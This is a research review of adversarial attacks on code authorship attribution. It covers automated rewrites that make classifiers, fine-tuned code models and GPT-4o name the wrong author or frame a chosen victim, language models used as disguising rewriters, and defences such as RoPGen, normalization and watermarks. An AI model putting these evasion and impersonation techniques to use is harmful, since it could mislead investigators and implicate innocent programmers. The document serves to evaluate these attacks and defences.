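Quiring and colleagues say that all the transformations are necessary to reach the reported success rates. The table can't establish that, because it only counts how often the attack used each family. Without loop conversions, for example, the search might have used another rename instead, with little effect on the success rate. Testing the claim would require running the attack five more times, leaving out one family each time.

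### Attacking without access to the scores

The researchers also tested the attack with a substitute model. They trained the real system on three files per author and the substitute on three different files per author. They ran this test only on the 2015 forest, which they considered the more robust of the two. The attacker again had two files by the victim.

Of the forgeries that fooled the substitute, 79% also fooled the real system. The attack as a whole succeeded in 52% of attempts. If the attacker submits only forgeries that worked on the substitute, the two figures imply that the search fooled the substitute about two-thirds of the time, because

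$$0.66 \times 0.79 \approx 0.52.$$

So the attack lost more at the first stage, where the attacker had access to scores, than in the transfer to the real system. Quiring and colleagues think this is because both models had little training data and so learned each person's habits less precisely. The drop from 77% to 52% also doesn't isolate the effect of access to the real system, since the amount of training data changed at the same time. The paper doesn't report how accurate the forest was with three files per author.

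Liu and colleagues object that the substitute had the same features, type of classifier and list of candidates as the system it stood in for. A person trying to fool a private police system would have to guess all three. A 52% success rate is still alarming for forgeries made without access to the trained model, but it applies to an attacker who knows the rest of the system's design.

### Whether a reader would notice

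Rewritten code is of little use for framing someone if it looks tampered with. Quiring and colleagues tested whether four undergraduates, six graduate students and five professional computer scientists could spot such code. Each participant received nine solutions to the same contest problem, all by different authors. Three were unmodified examples. Participants labeled the other six as original or modified, knowing that the attack had modified three of them.

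The participants labelled 60% of the files correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The undergraduates did best, at 66.7%, followed by the professionals at 60.0% and the graduate students at 55.6%, although these groups are too small to compare.

The paper concludes that it is hard to tell whether the attack has modified a file. Fifteen people can't show that very firmly. If every participant marked exactly three files as modified, only one set of individual results fits the published averages and standard deviations:

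| Files labelled correctly | Participants | Expected if all 15 guessed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 6 | 2 | 0.75 |
| 4 of 6 | 8 | 6.75 |
| 2 of 6 | 5 | 6.75 |
| 0 of 6 | 0 | 0.75 |

Fifteen people who were guessing would do at least this well about 6% of the time. The result is compatible with guessing, but also with a true rate of a little over 70%, which would mean that readers often notice something.

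Several participants mistook the original author's unused typedefs or inconsistent use of operators for signs of tampering. Contest programs are full of such quirks, which makes the attack's edits harder to notice. The edits would probably be easier to notice in a project with a style guide and code reviewers.

The bigger limitation is that participants judged only whether code looked modified, not whether it looked like the work of the programmer it was meant to incriminate. They saw no other code by that programmer, so they couldn't have judged the resemblance. An analyst who suspects a programmer would compare the disputed file with that programmer's known programs. Simko and colleagues came closer to this situation because their analysts had first learned the victim's style, but they tested forgeries that people had made by hand. The 2019 study didn't test its automatic forgeries this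 way.

### How far the conclusions reach

The 2019 experiments showed that software can automatically rewrite a program so that an accurate attribution system names the wrong author or one the attacker chose. One working attack is enough to prove this is possible. Liu and colleagues later reproduced the attack, but it succeeded less often. They trained each system on four files per author instead of seven, which may explain part of the difference.

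Quiring and colleagues also conclude that other systems with similar features and learning algorithms can't attribute code reliably when someone is trying to mislead them. Their evidence comes from only two systems, but later work supports the conclusion, since Liu and colleagues misled all six of the systems they attacked. However, all these systems had been trained only on unaltered code. Horlboge and colleagues found that also training a system on rewritten files restores much of the lost accuracy.

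The abstract goes further and calls current attribution methods "inappropriate for practical application". The experiments don't support a claim that broad. They don't show that attribution fails when nobody has altered the code, as with an old program whose author had no reason to hide. They also used only contest entries, averaging 74 lines, and the attack was designed for such entries, down to the default variable names. On C code from GitHub, Horlboge and colleagues found that the same tool gave authors no protection. Attribution may well be unfit for practical use for other reasons, such as poor accuracy on ordinary code, but showing that would require different data.

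Quiring and colleagues also advise that future systems not rely on features that compilers routinely manipulate, such as syntax and control flow. Their own figures suggest that names, imports and library calls are at least as unreliable, since control rewrites made up less than a tenth of the total. A direct test would be to attack a system that uses only the syntax tree. That was a realistic target, because the 2015 forest had already done well on syntactic features alone.

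The paper also reports a higher success rate than Simko's human forgers achieved. The gap is wide for evasion (99% against 80%) but smaller for impersonation (77% against 70%, or 71% against 70% when the attack had no samples of the victim's code). The impersonation gap doesn't mean much because the conditions were so different. The human forgers could copy lines and change the layout, and they faced 5 to 50 candidates instead of 204. The automatic attack's clearer advantage is that it ran thousands of times without anyone editing a file.

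Quiring and colleagues warn that their attack could trigger false allegations, which would make real-world use of attribution dangerous. The warning is justified if an institution accuses people based only on the top-ranked name, and more so if outsiders can submit files and read the scores. If an analyst also reads the code and compares it with the suspect's other work, the forgery has to fool the analyst too. The imitation of author P suggests that some forgeries would fail this check, but one example can't show how many.

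## Training attribution systems on rewritten code

The systems that Quiring and colleagues misled were trained only on unaltered files, so they could not learn which habits survive rewriting. If Alice always writes `for` loops, a classifier may rely on that, and converting them to `while` loops removes the evidence. The main defence is adversarial training, in which the defender rewrites Alice's files in many ways, labels every version "Alice" and trains the system on all of them. The system then relies less on features that differ between the versions and more on features that stay the same.

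Ideally, the defender would train on the most misleading rewrite of each file:

$$\min_f \sum_{(x,y)} \max_{x'\in S(x)} \ell(f,x',y)$$

Here $S(x)$ is the set of all programs the attacker can turn $x$ into, and the loss $\ell$ grows as the classifier $f$ becomes less confident in the true author $y$. Finding the worst rewrite means attacking every file again whenever the classifier changes, and the tree search takes minutes per file. Li and colleagues designed RoPGen to approximate this process with rewrites that software can produce in seconds.

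### A catalogue of habits

RoPGen starts from 23 style attributes covering C, C++ and Java code, which Li and colleagues also use in their attack. They left out layout, attributes that software can't change without altering what the program does, and attributes whose values few programmers use.

| Level | Attributes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 5 | `myCount` or `my_count`; names of temporary variables; `arr[i]` or `*(arr+i)` |
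| Statement | 14 | where variables are declared; `cin` or `scanf`; static or dynamic arrays |
| Basic block | 3 | `for` or `while`; `if (a && b)` or two nested `if` statements |
| Function | 1 | nesting depth or length of functions |

Sixteen of the attributes have only a few possible values. The other seven, such as variable names, can take an almost unlimited number of values and need more training examples.

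The software describes an author's style by averaging the numeric attributes over that author's files and ranking the values of the other attributes by frequency. It then changes the attributes of the source program that don't match the target author's style. In Li and colleagues' example, the source program nests its control statements three deep, while the target's programs average two. The temporary variable names, library calls and loop types also differ. The software changes all four attributes, splitting `main` into two functions to reduce the nesting.

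The software produces an imitation in 1.5 seconds on average because it never queries the attribution system. The tree search took 2,417 seconds per program against the same network.

### What RoPGen adds to the training

The defender first runs the imitation software on the training files. RoPGen rewrites each of Alice's files in the style of every other candidate but keeps her name on each version. With 204 candidates and seven training files each, this could produce 1,428 × 203 = 289,884 rewritten files. Alice's programs now appear with Bob's variable names and Carol's loops, so those features no longer reliably identify Bob or Carol.

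A second set of files contains smaller changes. If the defender has examples of successful attacks, RoPGen takes the sequence of rewrites used in each one and applies it to every training file. Otherwise, it changes one attribute at a time, such as turning a `while` loop into a `for` loop. The labels again stay the same.

The last part, gradient augmentation, changes how the network learns. In ordinary training, the gradient shows how to adjust the network's weights to reduce the loss. RoPGen adds the gradients of several smaller networks inside the full one. If a layer has 100 nodes and the chosen width is 0.8, the sub-network uses the first 80 nodes of that layer and the same share of every other layer. The full network trains on the original files and the imitations, while the sub-networks train on the lightly changed files. The total loss is

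$$L = \ell(\mathcal{N}(\theta,u),v) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\ell(\mathcal{N}(\theta_{w_j},u'),v')$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\theta_{w_j}$ for those in sub-network $j$. The file $u$ by author $v$ comes from the first set, and $u'$ by author $v'$ from the second. For the C++ contest data, Li and colleagues used three sub-networks, each at least 80% as wide as the full network. Because they share its weights, parts of the network learn to recognise an author without the rest. A rewrite that disturbs the evidence in some nodes should then be less likely to change the answer.

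### Results before and after

Li and colleagues tested RoPGen on the C++ contest files from the 2019 experiments and on three other collections:

| Source | Language | Files | Authors | Average lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Jam | Java | 2,396 | 74 | 139 |
| GitHub | C | 2,072 | 67 | 88 |
| GitHub | Java | 2,827 | 40 | 76 |

With the defence, the 2018 network's average accuracy on unaltered code rose from 88.8% to 91.4%, probably because it had more varied training data. The average accuracy of a second network, which reads paths through the syntax tree, fell from 85.8% to 79.3%. On the C++ contest files, the second network's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 67.6%.

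They used two attacks. One was the style imitation described above. For evasion, it picks the candidate whose style would require changing the most lines. The other was the tree search, limited to three rewrites per file and to the C and C++ collections. That limit is a large part of why its success rates are lower than in 2019. Averaged over both networks and all the applicable collections, the attacks succeeded this often:

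| Attack | Goal | Before RoPGen | After RoPGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style imitation | impersonation | 35.2% | 4.7% |
| Style imitation | evasion | 68.0% | 17.5% |
| Tree search | impersonation | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| Tree search | evasion | 59.6% | 37.7% |

Li and colleagues report average improvements of 22.8 percentage points for impersonation and 41.0 for evasion. Two-thirds of the results in each average come from style imitation, the attack that also produced the training files. Against the tree search alone, the improvements are 7.4 points for impersonation and 21.9 for evasion.

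Retraining gave even less protection against impersonation on the C++ contest files. With five rewrites allowed, the tree search impersonated the chosen victim in 38.8% of attempts against the original 2018 network and 37.7% against the retrained one. The success rate for evasion fell more, from 90.5% to 66.6%.

### Which parts help, and what they cost

Li and colleagues also trained the 2018 network on the C++ contest files with parts of RoPGen missing. The figures are attack success rates, with three rewrites allowed for the tree search:

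| Training | Tree search: impersonation | Tree search: evasion | Style imitation: impersonation | Style imitation: evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered files only | 22.2% | 87.7% | 43.9% | 94.8% |
| Plus imitations | 25.7% | 80.6% | 3.2% | 15.8% |
| Plus imitations and small changes | 21.3% | 62.7% | 3.8% | 15.4% |
| Full RoPGen, with sub-networks | 19.4% | 58.3% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| RoPGen without imitations | 27.0% | 61.3% | 25.0% | 65.0% |

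The imitations provide nearly all the protection against style imitation, and the small changes provide most of the protection against evasion by tree search. The sub-networks, the most original part of the method, lower the four rates by 0.4 to 4.4 points. No version does much against impersonation by tree search, and two are worse than no defence.

Training the path-based network on the C++ contest files took 65.5 seconds without RoPGen and 5,876 seconds (about 98 minutes) with it, about 90 times as long. The retrained network takes almost the same time to attribute a file (0.012 seconds instead of 0.010). The 98 minutes probably leaves out the time needed to produce tree-search examples, since a single one took 40 minutes against the 2018 network.

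### Rewrites that were not in the training data

Training an attribution system on one kind of rewriting may not protect it against another. Li and colleagues trained the 2018 network on tree-search examples but no imitations. On the C++ contest files, evasion by tree search fell from 87.7% to 61.4%, but evasion by style imitation rose from 94.8% to 100%. When they added imitations to the training data, evasion by imitation fell to 15.8%.

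None of the 23 attributes in RoPGen's catalogue covers inserted code that never runs or padding such as `2*4` in place of `8`, though other attacks use both. Li and colleagues didn't test RoPGen against either technique or against programmers who disguise their code by hand.

Language models widen the gap because they can make changes that no one has catalogued. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to change the style of code while preserving its function. Detailed, structured prompts mattered greatly, and the models had trouble keeping the programs intact. Both models are now several generations old, so this difficulty gives attribution systems little protection.

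A defender could also use language models to generate more varied training files. According to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), more varied rewrites are more likely to break the program. A broken program is less of a problem for attribution than for predicting what code does, because Alice is still its author. A rewrite that removes all of Alice's style is a greater problem, because the network can't learn anything useful from the label "Alice".

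General-purpose language models allow a simpler form of the defence, which is adding a warning to the prompt that the code may be disguised. Choi and colleagues found that such prompts raised accuracy to as much as 70% on files rewritten by the tree search.

### Testing against an informed attacker

A defence can look strong because the test used an attack designed for a different system. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) therefore recommends assuming that the attacker knows exactly how the defence works, except for secrets such as a random number. It describes tests with attackers who ignore the defence as "of very limited utility".

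*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that researchers should design the attack after they have finished the defence, and should count the best attack on each input. In RoPGen's results on the C++ contest files, the tree search evaded the retrained 2018 network for 58.3% of files and style imitation did so for 15.0%. An attacker who tried both would succeed on between 58.3% and 73.3% of files, depending on how many files both attacks succeeded on.

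A fair test of a retrained attribution system would rerun the search against that system, with rewrites chosen to exploit gaps in its training. RoPGen's tests fell short of this. The style imitation can't adapt to the system because it doesn't use the system's outputs. The tree search can, but Li and colleagues don't say whether they reran it on the retrained networks or reused programs that had fooled the original ones. If they reused them, a new search would probably succeed more often than they report.

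Even a test with an informed attacker can be too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all 13 published defences they examined, though the designers had tested nearly all of them against informed attackers. They also found that a model trained on an attack that often fails won't resist a stronger one.

The same thing happened in attribution. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* retrained a version of the 2018 network on tree-search examples. To reduce computation, it cut the search's maximum depth from 25 to 5 and its random sequences per node from 50 to 10. Training still took more than 20 days on a 72-core machine. The retrained network identified the right author for about 60% of files under the weakened attack, but only 25.1% under the full one.

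Their own defence converts every file to a standard form before training and attribution. Every `for` becomes a `while`, every `printf` becomes a `cout`, and typedefs disappear, so an attacker gains nothing by changing these constructs. Each step removes at least one non-standard construct, so a file with three `for` loops and two `printf` calls needs at most five steps. The normaliser covers 35 of the 42 rewriting options they count in Quiring and colleagues' tool. It leaves names unchanged because standardising them could obscure who wrote the code.

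They then tested an attacker who knew all this, started from the standard form and used only the seven remaining options. These are the accuracies for the 2018 network:

| Files | No defence | Adversarial training | Standard form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.4% | 76.7% | 78.7% |
| Attacked with all 42 options | 0.9% | 25.1% | 71.5% |
| Attacked with the seven remaining options | 21.1% | 26.2% | 49.9% |

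The informed attacker had fewer rewrites but did more damage against the standard form, because the other attacker wasted effort on changes that the normaliser reversed. A test without the informed attacker would have overstated accuracy under attack by more than 20 points, and by 33 points for the 2015 forest (70.2% instead of 37.3%). This is a much better test than RoPGen's, although the attacker still had only the rewrites in one tool. The defence also lowers accuracy on undisguised code by about ten points, since it erases real differences between programmers along with faked ones.

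### Defences from 2026

Some newer work seeks a mathematical guarantee that would hold against any attacker within a stated limit. In *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models for Intelligent Code Understanding*, Han, Song and colleagues (2026) criticize RoPGen because it takes a lot of computation, needs access to the model's parameters and provides no such guarantee. Their method doesn't change the model. It makes many copies of a file, randomly adds, replaces or deletes letters in 90% of the names in each copy, and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. An attack that depends on particular names tends to fail once their spelling changes.

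In a test on finding defects in code, this method cut the average attack success rate from 42.43% to 9.74% and lowered accuracy by 0.29 points. Its guarantee covers changes to an average of 1.63 names per file, which is little protection against someone who can rename every variable. The method would probably reduce accuracy more in attribution, where names are part of the evidence.

Ravich and Fire (2026), in *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories*, look for impostors who have taken over a developer's account. They trained a model on Linux kernel changes and the messages that describe them, then compared each new change with the account's earlier ones. For developers who were not in the training data, a pair of changes by the same person scored higher than a pair by different people about 93% of the time. When they applied the system to the 2021 attack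 on the PHP programming language, it ranked both forged changes in roughly the top 1% of the review queue.

Ravich and Fire simulated impostors by putting one developer's name on another's work, so the impostors made no attempt to imitate anyone. They call this the easiest case and leave deliberate mimicry to future work. In an open-source project, an impostor could study the maintainer's entire public history before writing any code.

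## Language models as attribution systems

RoPGen and the defences that followed it tried to harden attribution systems trained only on a few thousand labelled files. Language models learn from far more code before anyone uses them for attribution. Meta trained Code Llama, for example, on about 500 billion tokens of code. Some researchers fine-tune such a model, continuing its training on files with known authors. Others do no further training and put the files into a prompt.

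### Fine-tuned code models

In *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models*, Dipongkor, Yao and Moran fine-tuned seven code models on about 12,000 programs by 463 developers, from six collections. They gave each model an extra final layer that produces one score per author. When a file was too long for a model, they split it into chunks and added up each author's scores. For comparison, they trained a path-based network from 2021, which Li and colleagues had used alongside the 2018 network to test RoPGen.

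On the five collections of contest entries and GitHub files, the language models averaged 96% accuracy, while the path-based network scored between 71% and 97%. The sixth collection, which was new, contains 4,753 solutions in six languages by 198 users of LeetCode, a website where programmers practise on set problems. These programs are short, and good solutions to the same problem often look nearly identical. On this collection, the language models averaged 67% and the path-based network 32%.

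Longer files were much easier to attribute. DeepSeek-Coder, the most accurate model, named the right author for half of the LeetCode files with up to 50 tokens and 76% of those with 201 to 500. Dipongkor and colleagues also report an average accuracy of 94% on C# but only 64% on C++, which they explain by saying that C++ solutions resemble each other more. A simpler explanation is that only four people in the collection wrote C#, while 142 wrote C++, so the language alone narrows the candidates for a C# file to four.

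### One rewrite at a time

To test evasion, the researchers took the 4,072 LeetCode solutions that at least one language model had attributed correctly. They asked GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, to rewrite each solution 28 times, making a different change each time, which produced 114,016 programs. Typical changes were turning `for` loops into `while` loops, switching variable names from `plus_one` to `plusOne`, adding an unused parameter to every function, and deleting the comments.

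They submitted all of these to LeetCode, which tests every solution automatically, and it accepted 47,716 of them (41.85%). A parser then threw out rewrites where the requested change didn't apply, where GPT-4o hadn't made it, or where GPT-4o had changed something else as well. The remaining 35,498 programs, about nine per original file, went to the attribution systems:

| System | Parameters | Accuracy on untouched LeetCode files | Evasion after one rewrite | Evasion on files that all the models got right |
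|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContraBERT_C | 125 million | 66% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| ContraBERT_G | 125 million | 66% | 16.6% | 11.2% |
| CodeBERT | 125 million | 60% | 17.8% | 13.4% |
| GraphCodeBERT | 125 million | 66% | 17.9% | 11.8% |
| UniXcoder | 223 million | 68% | 25.4% | 16.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 1.3 billion | 74% | 28.7% | 19.2% |
| Path-based network | not given | 32% | 42.2% | not tested |
| Code Llama | 7 billion | 69% | 56.6% | not tested |

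Code Llama did worst, but the researchers didn't have enough memory to fine-tune all of it and adjusted only the equivalent of 0.24% of its parameters. Among the fully fine-tuned models, DeepSeek-Coder was the most accurate but also the easiest to mislead. It attributed 74% of files correctly, and about 71% of those were still correct after a single rewrite, which is roughly 53% of all files. The same calculation gives 56% for ContraBERT_C, so DeepSeek-Coder was no longer ahead after one rewrite.

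The evasion rates are shares of attempts, and a real attacker can make more than one. If nine rewrites of the same file each succeeded independently at CodeBERT's rate of 17.8%, at least one would work for 83% of files. They aren't independent, since some files are much closer to another author's style than others. The true figure is therefore lower, but probably still well above 17.8%. The attacker could also combine several rewrites, as the tree search does, which this test didn't allow.

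A second experiment in the same study shows that attackers do much better when they use the classifier's scores to choose their edits. Dipongkor and colleagues tested ALERT, which renames variables this way, on five of the models. It evaded attribution 67% to 80% of the time, averaging 72%, while GPT-4o's rewrites averaged 21% in that comparison. The five included both ContraBERT models, so even the most robust systems in the table were vulnerable to an attack that only changes names.

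Guidance doesn't explain the whole difference. The prompts that asked GPT-4o to rename variables only changed the naming convention, such as from `plus_one` to `plusOne`, while ALERT could replace the words. ALERT finds new names by having a model fill in hidden words, so it can't attack DeepSeek-Coder or Code Llama, which were never trained to do this. Dipongkor and colleagues consider ALERT impractical against a private system because the attacker has to know which public model the system started from. That is an obstacle, but there are not many popular code models, and an attacker with enough queries could try each in turn.

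The rewrites that misled the models most often were those that changed loops, altered functions, deleted comments and unused code, or added print statements, and these also affected the most lines. Comments are an unreliable basis for attribution because anyone can delete them in seconds. Horlboge and colleagues removed them before training, which somewhat reduces accuracy on undisguised code but prevents attackers from misleading the model by deleting comments.

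### Why some models lose less

To find out what each model relied on, Dipongkor and colleagues used a method called integrated gradients. It starts from a blank input, fades the real file in step by step, and adds up how much each token raises the score of the named author along the way. If $x$ is the file in numerical form, $x'$ the blank input and $F$ the author's score, the importance of entry $i$ is

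$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

They sorted the tokens into 14 categories, such as comments, names, operators and keywords, and averaged the importance of the tokens in each. The four smallest models spread importance fairly evenly across the categories. Of the others, UniXcoder concentrated it on names, Code Llama on keywords, and the path-based network on comments and preprocessor lines such as `#include`.

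According to the researchers, this explains the evasion rates. Suppose two classifiers both favour Alice over Bob by 6 points. The first gets 1.5 points each from comments, names, operators and statements. The second gets 7 points from comments and loses 1 on names. Deleting the comments leaves the first favouring Alice by 4.5 points, but the second now favours Bob by 1. The 2015 random forest had a similar weakness, and adding one `#include` was often enough to make it pick the wrong author.

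The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. The researchers found that the median rewrite affects 11 of the 14 categories, so a model that relies evenly on all of them would typically have only three left untouched, though the affected categories may keep some of their evidence. The researchers also attribute language models' resistance to the models' use of keywords and braces, which are hard to change, but the model that relied most on keywords was the easiest to mislead. The eight systems also differ in size, training data and amount of fine-tuning, any of which could produce the same ranking.

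### Teaching a model that two versions are the same program

The two ContraBERT models allow a cleaner comparison, because each is an existing model, CodeBERT or GraphCodeBERT, with extra training. That training is contrastive. The developers take a program and make a variant of it by renaming variables, reordering statements or inserting dead code. They then train the model to give the program and its variant similar vectors and to give other programs different ones. In the usual form of the loss,

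$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(z,z_j)/\tau}}$$

$z$ is the program's vector, $z^+$ is the variant's, and the $z_j$ belong to other programs. The function $s$ measures similarity, and the constant $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences in similarity. With $\tau=1$, a similarity of 0.9 to the variant and 0.8 to each of two other programs gives a loss of 1.03. If training lowers those two similarities to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.64.

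This contrastive training is close to adversarial training, except that it happens before the model learns to identify authors. It reduced evasion only slightly, from 17.8% to 15.7% for CodeBERT and from 17.9% to 16.6% for GraphCodeBERT. Dipongkor and colleagues found a substantial improvement only against renaming and reordering, which the contrastive training had already covered. RoPGen's protection was uneven in the same way.

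Contrastive training with these pairs also teaches a model to ignore names, which are part of a programmer's style. In this study, that didn't consistently hurt attribution. ContraBERT_C did better than CodeBERT on LeetCode (66% against 60%) but worse on a small set of C++ contest files (94% against 98%). For attribution, it would make more sense to choose the pairs by author, so that two files by the same author count as similar even if the files do different things.

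Ravich and Fire trained their model for Linux kernel changes in this way, starting from UniXcoder. It learned mostly from English rather than code. Given only the messages describing the changes, it scored a pair by the same person above a pair by different people 93.1% of the time, and adding the code raised this to 93.2%. For the forged PHP changes, which were very short, the code was nearly useless. Ranking by code alone put 11,700 ordinary changes ahead of the first forgery.

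Code became more useful than commit messages for detecting forgeries in a 2026 campaign called ForceMemo, in which attackers took over accounts and added large pieces of malicious code to Python projects. When changes were ranked by how suspicious their code looked, the typical forgery had one ordinary change ahead of it, compared with six when they were ranked by message. Ravich and Fire point out that messages are also easier to fake, because an impostor can copy their style from the project's public log.

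### Asking a general-purpose model

Choi and colleagues gave eight general-purpose models, without further training, pairs of C++ programs from the 2017 Code Jam and asked whether the same person had written both. Half of the 200 pairs had a single author, and the programs in a pair always solved different tasks. They tried a one-sentence prompt, a prompt that mentioned layout, lexical and syntactic features, and a long prompt with a checklist that ChatGPT had helped to write.

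Half the pairs were by the same author, so a system that ignores the code gets 50%. Several models scored close to that. Given the simple prompt, GPT-3.5 answered "different" almost every time, so it got all the different-author pairs right but only 7 of the 100 same-author pairs, for an accuracy of 53.5%. The smallest version of Llama 2 answered "same" almost every time and got 49%. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro did far better, with accuracies of up to 88.5% and 89%.

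The two best models also had to pick an author from a list, given one to three sample files per candidate, and could answer that nobody matched. For Java, with three candidates and one sample each, GPT-4o's overall accuracy was 56.5%. It named the right person in 99 of 100 cases when that person was on the list, but when the true author was absent, it still named one of the three candidates in 86 of 100 cases. Gemini did so in 33 of 100. GPT-4o would therefore often name an innocent suspect, even when nobody had altered the code.

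Longer lists of candidates don't fit into one prompt, so Choi and colleagues ran a tournament. They split 500 GitHub authors into groups of up to 12, had the model pick the author closest to the disputed file in each group, and sent the winners to the next round, narrowing the field from 500 to 42 to 4 to 1. With GPT-4o, the true author survived the first round 91% of the time, the second 77.3% and the last 66%. Each attribution cost about $1.58. This is impressive with only one sample file per author. However, the files came from repositories with a single contributor, so style and subject are as hard to separate here as in Abuhamad and colleagues' GitHub data.

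### What rewriting did to GPT-4o's answers

For the test with disguised code, Choi and colleagues reused two sets of rewrites, one from the tree search and one from RoPGen's style imitation. To test evasion, they paired an unmodified program by Alice with another of her programs rewritten to look like Bob's, so the right answer was "same". To test impersonation, they paired Alice's program with one of Bob's rewritten to look like hers, so the right answer was "different".

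The researchers emphasise GPT-4o's accuracy of 65.5% on the tree-search files, which they convert into an attack success rate of 34.5% and set beside the 77.3% and 81.3% that Quiring and colleagues had reported. That comparison doesn't work. The older figures are for impersonation among 204 candidates, while 34.5% averages evasion and impersonation and includes mistakes that GPT-4o would have made anyway. The separate counts are more useful:

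| Prompt | Rewrites | Same-author pairs judged "different" (of 100) | Two-author pairs judged "same" (of 100) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | none | 16 | 8 | 88.0% |
| Simple | tree search | 68 | 12 | 60.0% |
| Simple | style imitation | 69 | 13 | 59.0% |
| Long | none | 6 | 24 | 85.0% |
| Long | tree search | 44 | 25 | 65.5% |
| Long | style imitation | 56 | 26 | 59.0% |

Evasion worked, and with the simple prompt GPT-4o failed to recognise 68 of 100 disguised programs, up from 16 without disguise. Impersonation hardly worked. The number of other programmers GPT-4o mistook for Alice rose from 8 to 12 with the simple prompt and from 24 to 25 with the long one, and differences that small could easily be chance. The 25 can't all be counted as successful forgeries, because GPT-4o made 24 such mistakes on undisguised code.

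An accuracy of 65.5% is much weaker than it sounds, because guessing gives 50%, and so does answering "different" every time, which is roughly what Gemini did. With the second prompt, it recognised 13 of the 100 disguised programs and rejected 94 of the 100 impostors, for an accuracy of 53.5%. This tendency to answer "different" partly explains the low impersonation rate. It is hard to frame someone using a model that answers "different" whenever it is unsure, but such a model also fails to identify programmers who change their style a little.

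Some evidence of authorship survived the disguise. GPT-4o answered "same" for 32 of 100 disguised programs by the true author and for only 12 of 100 imitations by someone else. Warning the model in the prompt that the code might be disguised raised these figures to 46 and 16. The warning made the model more likely to answer "same" for both groups, and only part of the increase came from being better at telling the two apart.

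All these figures come from a transfer test, in which the attackers optimised the tree-search rewrites against the older systems and not against GPT-4o. Many of the rewrites still evaded GPT-4o, so it must rely on some of the same coding habits as the older systems. A direct attack would probably do better, because the prompts asked GPT-4o to explain each answer, and an attacker who got back "both programs use the same typedefs" would know what to change next. The attackers did not run such a search, so the 12% is weak evidence that GPT-4o resists impersonation by a determined attacker.

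The baseline on unmodified code may also be inflated, because Code Jam entries are public and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have trained on them. They collected new GitHub files to rule this out for the tournament, but ran the robustness test only on Code Jam.

### Attacks that carry over between models

Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, designed an attack for when the attacker can't see the attribution system at all. It inserts a few lines that do nothing useful, such as an `if False:` block, an unused variable or a function that nobody calls. To choose where, it hides one line at a time and measures how far this moves the program's vector in a publicly available code model. It then tries different insertions at each chosen place, preferring those that have worked well and giving a bonus to those it has rarely tried, much like the selection formula for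 tree search.

With up to three insertions per file, evasion succeeded 25.5% of the time against a fine-tuned CodeBERT, 22.6% against CodeT5 and 29.7% against UniXcoder. Random insertions succeeded 15% to 20% of the time. More insertions raised the rates, reaching 58% against CodeT5 with fifteen per file, but that many roughly doubled the program's token count. As with *SHIELD*, most of the added code would disappear if an analyst stripped unused code first.

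The method is also less independent of the target than Li and Tang suggest, since their formula for rating an insertion includes whether the attack succeeded. One of their six insertions, `print("")`, changes the program's output by adding a blank line.

The paper's abstract gives a much higher figure, a success rate of up to 64% against larger language models, but this figure doesn't measure authorship evasion. The models had to judge whether the original and altered programs do the same thing, and the 64% comes from files meant for finding defects. The paper lists up to 41.6% for the larger models on authorship files, but the question was the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether these models would have named the wrong author.

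### Language models as rewriters

An attacker can also use a language model to disguise code, provided it doesn't break the program. In an early attempt, Horlboge and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to change the coding style of 240 C programs from Code Jam. It returned altered code every time, but 11% of the results had syntax errors and another 37% crashed or behaved differently. Only about half were usable, so the researchers left the idea to future work.

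GPT-4o's 41.85% on LeetCode is even lower, but it probably understates how well the model rewrote code. In 25 of the 28 prompts, Dipongkor and colleagues told it to answer "NA" if the change didn't apply, for instance when a file had no `switch` statement to convert, and "NA" can't pass LeetCode's tests. The total of 114,016 equals the number of files times the number of prompts, so it seems to include these answers. If so, an unknown share of the rejections were cases where there was nothing to rewrite.

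Newer models have long overtaken GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so neither failure rate is much evidence of what an attacker can do now. Even for the old models, the rates describe a single attempt. Someone disguising one program can run its tests, tell the model what went wrong and ask again, and needs only one version that works. The harder problem, which Dristi and Dwyer found, is that a rewrite can pass all the available tests and still behave differently from the original.

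Readers may not notice the rewriting either. Dipongkor and colleagues had four doctoral students and one of the researchers check samples of GPT-4o's output, and the five raters judged nearly all of it to be plausible human code. The exceptions had too many print statements. But the raters knew that GPT-4o had altered every program and had no unaltered programs for comparison, so the result shows only that the code looked normal.

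Recent work on code watermarks treats rewriting by language models as a routine threat. These watermarks are hidden patterns that a model leaves in the code it generates so that others can trace the code's origin. In *RoCoMark*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that existing watermarks often degrade badly when a language model rewrites the code without changing its function. They attribute this to training that hardens watermarks against a set of limited edits, whereas a language model reworks the whole program, differently each time. They train their own system against a rewriter that keeps changing its strategy in response.

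These results don't carry over directly to attribution because watermarks, unlike coding style, are deliberate signals. But an attribution system trained on a fixed list of changes, as RoPGen is, has the same mismatch.

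## Why a wrong attribution is not anonymity

In the earlier example with 300 decision trees, Alice can evade attribution by moving eleven votes to Bob. The system then attributes the code to Bob, with 51 votes to Alice's 49. The other 200 votes go to a few hundred people, about one each at most, so anyone who reads the whole list sees Alice and Bob far above the rest. If Bob turns out to have been in hospital when the code appeared, Alice is the only suspect left.

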